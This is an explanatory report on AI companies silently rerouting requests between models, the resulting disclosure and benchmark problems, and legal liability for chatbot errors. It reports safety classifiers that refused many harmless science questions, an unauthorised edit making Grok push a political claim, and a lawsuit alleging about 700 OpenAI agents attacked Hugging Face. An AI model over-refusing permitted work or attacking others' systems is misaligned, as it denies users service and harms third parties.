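| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks that Fable completed alone |

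The overall Vals Index hardly moved, but the GPQA Diamond score fell by 37.62 percentage points. This test has 198 graduate-level science questions, so Opus supplied about 75 of the roughly 185 correct answers in Fable's higher score. Anthropic reports 94.1 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without Fable's extra safeguards. The lower score therefore measures how often a classifier mistook a science question for a dangerous one, and is little evidence of the underlying model's knowledge.

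The results from Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks, and in some cases Opus took over partway through. Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Where the safeguards diverted the work to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. Fable's reported average was 22.0 percent, also below GPT-5.5's. If 35 percent of tasks had scored 17.6 and the rest 22.8, the average would be 21.0, so the evaluators must have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

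Evaluators had to search logs to tell the two models' work apart. Some ran the tests in Claude Code, which recorded each switch in a separate log event but not in the answer itself. A tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus's work to Fable.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, 20.9 percent of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3 percent, Mythos 88.0 and Opus 82.7. If fallback had struck trials at random and simply brought them down to Opus's average, Fable should have scored about

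88.0 − 0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) ≈ 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Mythos may have had an unusually large advantage on the flagged tasks, or changing models halfway through may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block the core task.

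A company deciding whether to buy Fable would probably want the blended score, since that is the service it will get, while a researcher tracking what frontier models can do needs the score without Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a blended score may become outdated even if neither model changes. Separately, the ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts, which would have included the foundation's private questions.

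### GPT-5.3-Codex requests that GPT-5.2 answered

Four months before Fable's release, OpenAI had used a similar fallback with less notice. It launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. When automated monitors flagged requests for suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI's software sent some of them to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

How much performance a user lost depended on the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for the two models on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering (56.8 and 55.6 percent), but a much wider gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (77.3 and 62.2 percent).

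OpenAI told customers about the arrangement in the same launch post, in a sentence saying that some requests "may be automatically routed" to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day for the security professionals most likely to trigger the monitors, described the monitors but did not mention the rerouting.

On 12 February, a paying user who had been working with Codex since the morning noticed that it had become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found a completed response with the model name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". He posted the line on the discussion site Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026) and asked whether others had seen the same thing. A later commenter reported that the problem had returned even for a user who had verified his identity with OpenAI. The response from OpenAI's servers included the correct model name, but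 Codex hadn't displayed it where an ordinary user would see it.

OpenAI then appears to have promised to tell users when it rerouted them to another model. A user in its forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a passage, apparently from the company, about plans to do this in every version of Codex. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, the notice existed by the end of April. Codex also recorded the change of model in its session files. Vaughan warned companies with compliance duties that their sessions might run on a different model from the one they had configured.

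The notice didn't fix the classifier's mistakes. Vaughan cites a user whom the system flagged in April while he was reorganising an interface in his own code, which involved no security work. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account, so mistaken flags on some requests might affect many other harmless ones.

For API customers, OpenAI chose to return an error rather than substitute another model. An error is inconvenient, but developers can tell that the model they requested did not answer. The forum post quotes a policy under which the company may temporarily revoke access to GPT-5.3-Codex and return the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI still describes temporary limits of this kind for its more recent cyber models.

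With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the procedure in Codex again. Codex now shows a message when a safety check will take extra time, and may let the user switch to a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control". This commitment is useful, but it doesn't cover switches made for other reasons.

### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI had already faced this complaint about ChatGPT. In September 2025 it began sending some emotional or sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had picked. It had announced in a blog post on 2 September that a reasoning model would answer if OpenAI's software detected, for example, signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected.

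Subscribers noticed the change towards the end of the month. Many had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, because they liked its manner, and some of their messages now got replies in a different style. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router, which OpenAI kept, worked message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

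There is a good argument for rerouting here, since a person in crisis may need a more careful answer than a model chosen for its friendliness would give. An abrupt notice about the change could also make them feel worse. But disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and it is awkward to rely on a chatbot's own account of which model is writing, because that account is generated like any other text. A small label beside each message would have informed users without interrupting them.

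### Grok's system prompt

The instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, changed without notice to users, while the model apparently stayed the same. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users discovered the change because Grok answers publicly on X, and the replies were so plainly off topic that people collected and shared them.

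The next day, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said it violated the company's internal policies. The person who made the change, whom xAI did not name, had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

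xAI's explanation fits what users saw, but it is the company's own account of an internal event. The public replies showed that something had gone wrong, but not who had edited the prompt or approved the edit. People noticed the problem partly because the instruction was clumsy. If it had affected only direct questions about South Africa, many readers would probably have taken the replies for the model's usual opinion.

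### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's redirection of requests from one model to another in September 2026 is the mildest of the five cases, because the company announced it in advance. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that it was phasing out V4 Pro. From 04:00 UTC on 14 September, requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" would go to V4.1 Flash and be charged at Flash's lower price. The redirection was to last until the launch of V4.1 Pro, for which DeepSeek gave no date.

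DeepSeek emailed its API customers about the switch from V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. The email, which lionkor (2026) posted on Hacker News as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, gave the time of the switch and invited feedback from customers comparing the two models. DeepSeek justified the change with internal and external tests in which V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and completion time. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) also reported the plan before it took effect.

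Critics accepted that customers would pay less. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) puts the new output price at roughly a third of the old one, but objects that the old model name would now return a different model's answers. A developer of education software pointed out that each new model follows safety instructions somewhat differently, so his team has to repeat its content safety review. Average test results can't replace that review, and four days is a short time to complete it.

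DeepSeek could have returned an error for the retired name instead. That would have forced every customer to choose a replacement, but it would also have broken products whose owners missed the email. Redirection keeps those products running, but their owners may never test the new model. It can also mislead auditors, because a log that stores only the requested name would show "deepseek-v4-pro" both before and after the switch.

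### Who learns of a change

The people who read about Fable's hidden safeguard in its 319-page card were mostly researchers and bloggers, and they got the policy reversed in about a day. A notice in the app might not have achieved that, because it would have described one flagged request at a time rather than the policy behind it. But even someone who had read the whole card couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer they received.

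A notice in the interface tells the user about a particular answer only if he uses the developer's own product. The hotel's guest was reading the hotel's website, so he wouldn't have seen a notice in the developer's app if the small model's developer had sent his question to a fallback model. An auditor who arrives a month later won't see the notice either, unless somebody saved it.

A field in the machine-readable response goes to software, which can store it with the answer or stop if the wrong model answered. In the hotel's case, that software belongs to the platform operator, so the guest learns of a switch only if both the operator and the hotel pass the information on. Even the Codex user and the evaluators of Fable, who were technically skilled, had to look through logs.

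Model names also reveal only some kinds of change. The name in the log exposed the switch to GPT-5.2. But under Fable's original safeguard, a response could have been correctly labeled Fable 5 even if Anthropic's software had rewritten the prompt, and Grok's replies came from Grok throughout. The record would have to identify the instructions as well as the model to catch changes like these. Readers would also need a reason to trust the record, since the company that made the change usually writes it.

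## Who should answer for a harmful output, and what do courts decide?

The guest who lost the money he paid for his room could complain to the hotel, the platform operator or the model developer, and each could plausibly blame another. In the few cases so far, the business that dealt with the injured person has been the obvious target for a claim, but a long-running American lawsuit may extend liability to a software vendor.

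### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in a 1980 article about public officials. He called it the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge can be unfair, since a minister may have had no way of knowing what a junior official did, and blaming the whole organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, knew and could have done differently.

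In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She added three more barriers to accountability: the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' insistence on owning software without accepting liability for it. The hotel, for example, could call the reply a glitch or blame the AI.

Training a model involves still more people. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points to those who produced the data, ranked the outputs and wrote the guiding principles. When a model fails, it is often the only visible party, so it gets blamed instead of the people behind it. Singhal concludes that only people and institutions can answer for a failure, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This test is sensible, but tracing the error to thousands of people who once ranked outputs would not give the guest a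 practical defendant.

In a 2023 study of AI supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe companies linked by flows of data, each able to see only a short distance along the chain. In the same year, David Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers, many of whom thought dealing with possible harms was somebody else's job because they were building modules for others to use. Orchestration makes that attitude easy to hold, because the people who build the router don't write the hotel's templates and the hotel's staff don't decide which guest gets which template.

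### Four grounds for responsibility

Reed and colleagues would assign responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. In the refund case, control, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm would place responsibility on different companies. The hotel's promise to the guest is another basis for assigning it.

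The platform operator had most of the control over the choice, because its router picked both the small model and the short template. However, the router could pick that template only because the hotel had written it and left it available. The hotel may also have chosen the cost setting that favoured the small model.

The hotel knew what "NR" meant and that its short template lacked the exception, the operator knew what its router counted as easy, and the developer knew how often its small model overlooked details. None of them could see the whole risk, so the hotel might argue that the error was unforeseeable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), however, common-law decisions require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. A hotel can easily foresee that a chatbot will sometimes misstate its refund policy.

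Prevention is a matter of cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic test in 1947, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose 100 guests a year with non-refundable bookings ask about refunds, one in ten gets a wrong answer, and each of those guests loses €400. The expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × €400 = €4,000 a year. Adding the missing sentence to the short template might cost the hotel €50 in staff time, so the hotel should have added it.

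The operator might instead spend €20,000 on a check that compares a customer's templates and warns when one omits an exception that another contains. That would be poor value for protecting a single hotel, but if 1,000 customers had similar gaps, fixing them one at a time would cost €50,000. With these figures, the operator can prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers once more than 400 of them have the problem. A court considering a case about one guest and one hotel may easily miss this.

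Only the hotel should answer for the promise, because the hotel told the guest on its website that he could cancel for a full refund. The other companies may have made promises to the hotel about accuracy or service, but they promised nothing to the guest, who had no reason to know they existed.

In this comparison, the developer bears fairly little responsibility, because its model was inexpensive and imperfect in ways that customers could expect. It would bear much more if it had secretly weakened the model, as Anthropic's original safeguard for Claude Fable 5 allowed. The developer would then have had both the control and the knowledge, and the hotel couldn't have prevented the error by testing the model a week earlier.

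### The developer, the integrator or everyone?

One argument for holding the developer responsible is that its mistakes spread widely. Singhal compares a trained model to a component whose copies all share a defect, so a flaw in one source of the model's judgement reaches every deployment at once. The developer can correct the flaw centrally, and it usually has more money and technical skill than its customers. Having to pay for the resulting harm would give it a reason to find such flaws before release.

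Developer liability is difficult because a developer sells the same model for children's stories, legal drafting and hotel bookings. The small model's developer, for example, had never heard of the "NR" rate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules aimed at a general-purpose model may fail to track where the risk arises, and recommends looking at the use and the whole chain of risk around it. Supporters of developer liability can reply that it could be limited to defects that appear across many uses, undisclosed changes, and instructions that only the developer can see. That reply is persuasive, but somebody else would still have to answer for the guest's ordinary refund dispute.

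One argument for holding the integrator responsible is that it chose to use the model's answer. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses promise theory, a way of analysing how independent parts of a system cooperate. He argues that since no party can make promises on another's behalf, the party that receives an output is responsible for accepting it and acting on it. The software around a language model doesn't have to follow a foolish recommendation. On this view, the hotel should have checked the reply before displaying it.

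Burgess's principle works best when the receiver can inspect what it accepts and refuse it. The hotel couldn't see the routing decision, and it had bought the service so that its staff wouldn't have to read every reply. Burgess also assigns the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all, which leads to the awkward conclusion that the guest is partly to blame for believing the hotel. Reed and colleagues object more generally that putting the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control.

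The integrator can do more than its critics assume. The hotel could have tested the assistant with non-refundable bookings, required routing records in its contract, or chosen another supplier. Liability gives it a reason to do so. A hotel chain has some bargaining power with a platform operator, but a family guesthouse that accepts standard terms has very little.

Joint and several liability would let the guest recover his full €400 from any company legally responsible for the loss. Suppose a court found the hotel 60 percent at fault, the operator 30 percent and the developer 10 percent. The guest could collect €400 from the hotel, which could then seek €120 from the operator and €40 from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, he would need to pursue all three, perhaps in different countries, and would lose €120 if the operator was bankrupt.

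Developers can fairly complain that joint liability makes the richest company an insurer for its most careless customers. The right to recover from the others only reduces this problem, since a bankrupt hotel can't reimburse anyone. Setting the shares also requires evidence of what each component contributed, and the figures of 60, 30 and 10 are invented. For small consumer claims, it seems best to let the guest recover from the hotel and leave the hotel to pursue its suppliers. Joint liability matters more for serious injuries, where the hotel may be unable to pay.

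### An airline answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, closely resembles the refund case. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

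Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an inaccurate statement, a failure to take reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another, so Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 including interest and fees.

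The tribunal could decide the case without knowing which model had answered or what its instructions were. Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, and no software vendor took part. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is straightforward and would probably appeal to many of them.

The hotel would have one better argument than Air Canada did, because its guest had chosen a non-refundable rate and his booking confirmation may have said so plainly. A court could find it unreasonable to rely on a chatbot that contradicted the confirmation. The guest could answer that hotels often make exceptions and that he had asked the chatbot because he wasn't sure.

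### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley's lawsuit tests whether an injured person can sue the supplier of the business he dealt with. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a human resources company, and says he was unsuccessful every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

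The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue because Workday's customers had allegedly handed its tools the job of rejecting applicants, which is customarily an employer's work. Judge Rita Lin saw no basis for treating an automated agent differently from a human one. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

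Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet maker. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly took part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using the tool don't know. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers could succeed only if they knew. If vendors couldn't be liable as agents, it appeared that nobody would be. This would be a case of Thompson's problem of many hands, because one company had the knowledge and another did the hiring.

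In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the same court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join his age claim. The group covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. It excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer selected. Workday can argue later that employers' preferences caused any disparity.

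In June 2026, Lin let most of the recent amendments to the case proceed, including claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

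Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, reports that the court will hear the applicants' request for a full class action on 9 March 2027. Strydom also describes two rulings that will make proof harder. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts don't let it freely open the separate accounts that hold the data. Workday can also withhold its bias testing of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results for legal advice. An employer that expects to rely on the vendor's tests in its own defence may therefore be unable to get them.

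Lin's distinction would fit routers quite well. The router would resemble the spreadsheet if the hotel had written a rule sending every refund question to the short template, and would look more like Workday's alleged tools if the operator's own classifier had labeled the question easy. But her ruling interprets discrimination statutes that expressly mention agents, so it doesn't give the hotel's guest a claim against the platform operator.

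### Blaming the machine in California

California has removed the kind of defence that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't escape liability by asserting that the AI caused it autonomously. Those verbs are broad enough to cover the developer, the platform operator and the hotel.

AB 316 alone doesn't make any of them liable. The guest would still need a legal claim, such as misrepresentation, and evidence to support it. The defendants could also dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another company was at fault. For example, the hotel could no longer blame the AI itself, but it could blame the operator's router, and the operator could answer that the template was defective. The law is therefore likely to make records of each company's part more valuable in court.

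A newer California case, which has only just begun, concerns a developer's tests of its own models, so the court may never need to divide fault between a developer and its customers. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that about 700 of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the claims in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* as unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

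### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives people who suffer physical harm a different way to seek compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. A company that substantially modifies an older product, possibly through a software update, may bring it under the new rules.

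The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the directive covers, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release.

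The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. The refund doesn't qualify because it is a purely financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims for AI, so a guest in the EU would have to rely on national contract, consumer or negligence law.

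Suppose instead that a guest with a nut allergy asks the same assistant whether the breakfast pastries are safe. The router chooses a short template without the allergy information, the model's reply is yes, and the guest ends up in hospital. He has suffered a personal injury, and the directive gives him several possible defendants.

The manufacturer of the whole product is liable. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and was part of it under the product manufacturer's control. Components can be intangible, so a model or a router may count. A hotel that offers the assistant under its own name might be the manufacturer, although courts will have to decide how far this applies to a chat window on a business's own website. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the guest can recover the full amount from any of them.

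A component maker has a defence if the problem came from the design of the larger product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The small model's developer would point to the missing allergy information and argue that its component worked normally. Accepting that defence seems reasonable when the template is at fault, but the defence would be much weaker if the prompt contained the full information and the model ignored it.

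The guest would need records that he doesn't have. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also provides presumptions that a defendant may rebut.

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered | The product was defective |
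| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the guest shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the harm, or both |

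The last presumption could matter greatly for orchestration layers. An operator can't disclose a routing decision it never recorded, so it might avoid the presumption for withholding evidence. But the missing record would help the guest show that proof was excessively difficult, and the operator would have little evidence to rebut him.

A harder problem is that the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because its health column gave dangerous advice about horseradish. A developer could argue that "yes, the pastries are safe" is also just information. The guest could reasonably reply that software generated the sentence for him and a defect in that software made it wrong, but courts have yet to settle the point.

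### How contracts move the cost

After the hotel has paid its guest, its contract with the platform operator largely determines whether it can recover the money. The operator has a separate contract with the model developer. The terms that matter most are indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims against the other party, and liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other.

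Anthropic and OpenAI published similar standard business terms in 2025. Each company promised, with exceptions, to defend paying customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property. Customers had to cover claims connected with such things as their own inputs or prohibited uses, and OpenAI's business terms have also included claims connected with the applications that customers build. Both companies generally limited liability to the fees from the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses, again with exceptions. Large customers can negotiate different contracts.

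The indemnity for intellectual property wouldn't help with a wrong answer about a refund. If the guest sued the developer, the developer could argue that the refund template was part of its customer's input and ask the platform operator to pay under the customer's indemnity. The operator would then look for a similar clause in its contract with the hotel.

A liability cap can leave the customer with most of the loss, even when the operator is at fault. If the cap is based on fees, a cheap service has a low cap, even if an error in it can be expensive. Suppose the short template misled 50 guests with bookings worth €400 each, and the hotel refunded all €20,000. If the operator was entirely at fault but its contract capped liability at the €6,000 the hotel had paid in the past year, the hotel would still lose €14,000.

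None of this normally binds the guest, because he didn't agree to it, so a cap between the hotel and the operator can't reduce what the hotel owes him. The hotel could put a disclaimer in its own terms, but consumer law may prevent it from relying on an unfair one, and the Product Liability Directive prohibits contracts that exclude or limit the injured person's rights under the directive. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open question, and warn that it could discourage useful agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Caps make that concern more serious for integrators, who could owe a customer the full amount and recover very little from a supplier.

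### Proving what the software produced

A case may also depend on whether a court will accept the output or the logs as evidence. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. How much the model's identity matters therefore depends on what the party claims the item is.

To prove that the hotel's website promised him a refund, the guest can offer a screenshot and testify that he took it. The hotel can challenge the screenshot with its own transcript. It doesn't matter whether the small model, the large one or a cached answer supplied the words, because the hotel displayed them.

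In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case about a family trust, a New York judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should examine its reliability before admitting it. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, but a calculation should give the same result each time.

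One way to authenticate such evidence, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), reports a concern that routing may break the chain of evidence, because a lawyer may be unable to identify the model, version or numerical precision behind an output. The concern is sound when accuracy is in dispute, but not every chatbot reply needs this proof. The rule offers (b)(9) only as an example, and the guest's testimony may be enough.

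The federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if the same evidence from a human witness would. The party offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. That would be difficult if nobody knew which model had produced the evidence.

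This problem would be hardest in the hotel's claim against the platform operator, because the hotel would have to prove why the reply was wrong. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify an electronically generated record, so that no witness has to testify in court just to authenticate it. The hotel's records manager could certify the chat transcript but would know nothing about the router. Someone at the operator would have to certify the routing log, and even an authentic log might record only the model requested, as in the DeepSeek case.

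English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on faulty accounting data, made many lawyers distrust that presumption. Even if the presumption were sound, it would be little help to the hotel, because the court would still need to know that the router sent the guest's question to the small model with the short template. The router may have been working exactly as its makers intended when it did so.

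## What do regulators require each company to do and to record?

A court could learn which model and template the router picked only if someone had kept a record. The EU AI Act doesn't require the hotel, the platform operator or the model developer to keep one for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But the hotel could turn its existing software into such a system by writing one new template.

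### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the parts people need to use it, such as a chat window.

A model provider must write technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A system provider is responsible for the finished system, including its instructions and how its parts work together, while a deployer has lighter duties.

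Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the chain more finely, into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Neither these labels nor the Act's own describe a company whose main business is routing requests, so a platform operator has to work out its role from what it sells.

| Company | Likely role for the refund assistant | Most relevant duty |
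|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it |
| Platform operator | Provider of an AI system, if it sells the router and models as one product | Design the system so that guests know they are dealing with AI |
| Hotel | Deployer, or provider if it had the assistant built and runs it under its own name | As provider, the same notice to guests |

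The notice to guests has been required since August 2026, but it doesn't have to name the model or mention any instructions. The guest with the "NR" booking could therefore have read it without learning about the short template.

The companies may also answer to different supervisors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, explains that the European Commission's AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That would normally include ChatGPT. The hotel's assistant, which combines the work of three companies, is harder to investigate but would normally fall to a national authority.

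### How a template can make a system high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under certain EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation.

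Suppose the hotel advertises for a night receptionist and receives 300 applications. A manager writes a template that begins "Score this applicant from 1 to 10 for the job below". The hotel's software sends each CV to the same platform operator, which uses the same router and the same two models as before. The hotel now has a system for evaluating job candidates, which is a purpose on the list, even though nobody has retrained a model or changed the router's code.

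Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), analyses a similar case in which a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool gives the model a job description and a batch of CVs in an engineered prompt template, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it has made no technical change to that system.

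The rule he applies is in Article 25, which sets out three ways for a distributor, deployer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies can still agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
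- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The hotel's manager did the last of these with one sentence. The hotel would now need a risk management process, technical documentation, human oversight and automatic logging, and would have to register the system in an EU database. It would also need a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the provider normally carries out this check itself, so the hotel would assess its own system.

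The hotel can't avoid this by having the manager read the scores before choosing anyone. In the Annex III section of its draft, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement doesn't affect whether a purpose is on the list. Human involvement can help show that the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption. But a system that profiles people can't be exempted, and a program that scores applicants from their CVs probably does profile them.

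Schnurr's harder case is a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department ranks applicants by hand, but some of its staff ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody has built a recruiting tool, yet an employee's prompt may function much like the hotel's template. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. A high one might let a company avoid the rules by leaving its staff to type the instructions themselves.

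### Why a prompt doesn't create a new model

The test for becoming a model provider is quite different. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a company which modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the indicative test, which compares the computing power used for the modification with the computing power used to train the original model:

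modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

Writing a prompt uses no training compute, so the left side is zero. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, is far below the threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer trained the small model on 10 trillion tokens and the hotel fine-tuned it on 50 million tokens of past conversations, the hotel would have used about 0.0005 percent of the original compute, compared with a threshold of about 33 percent.

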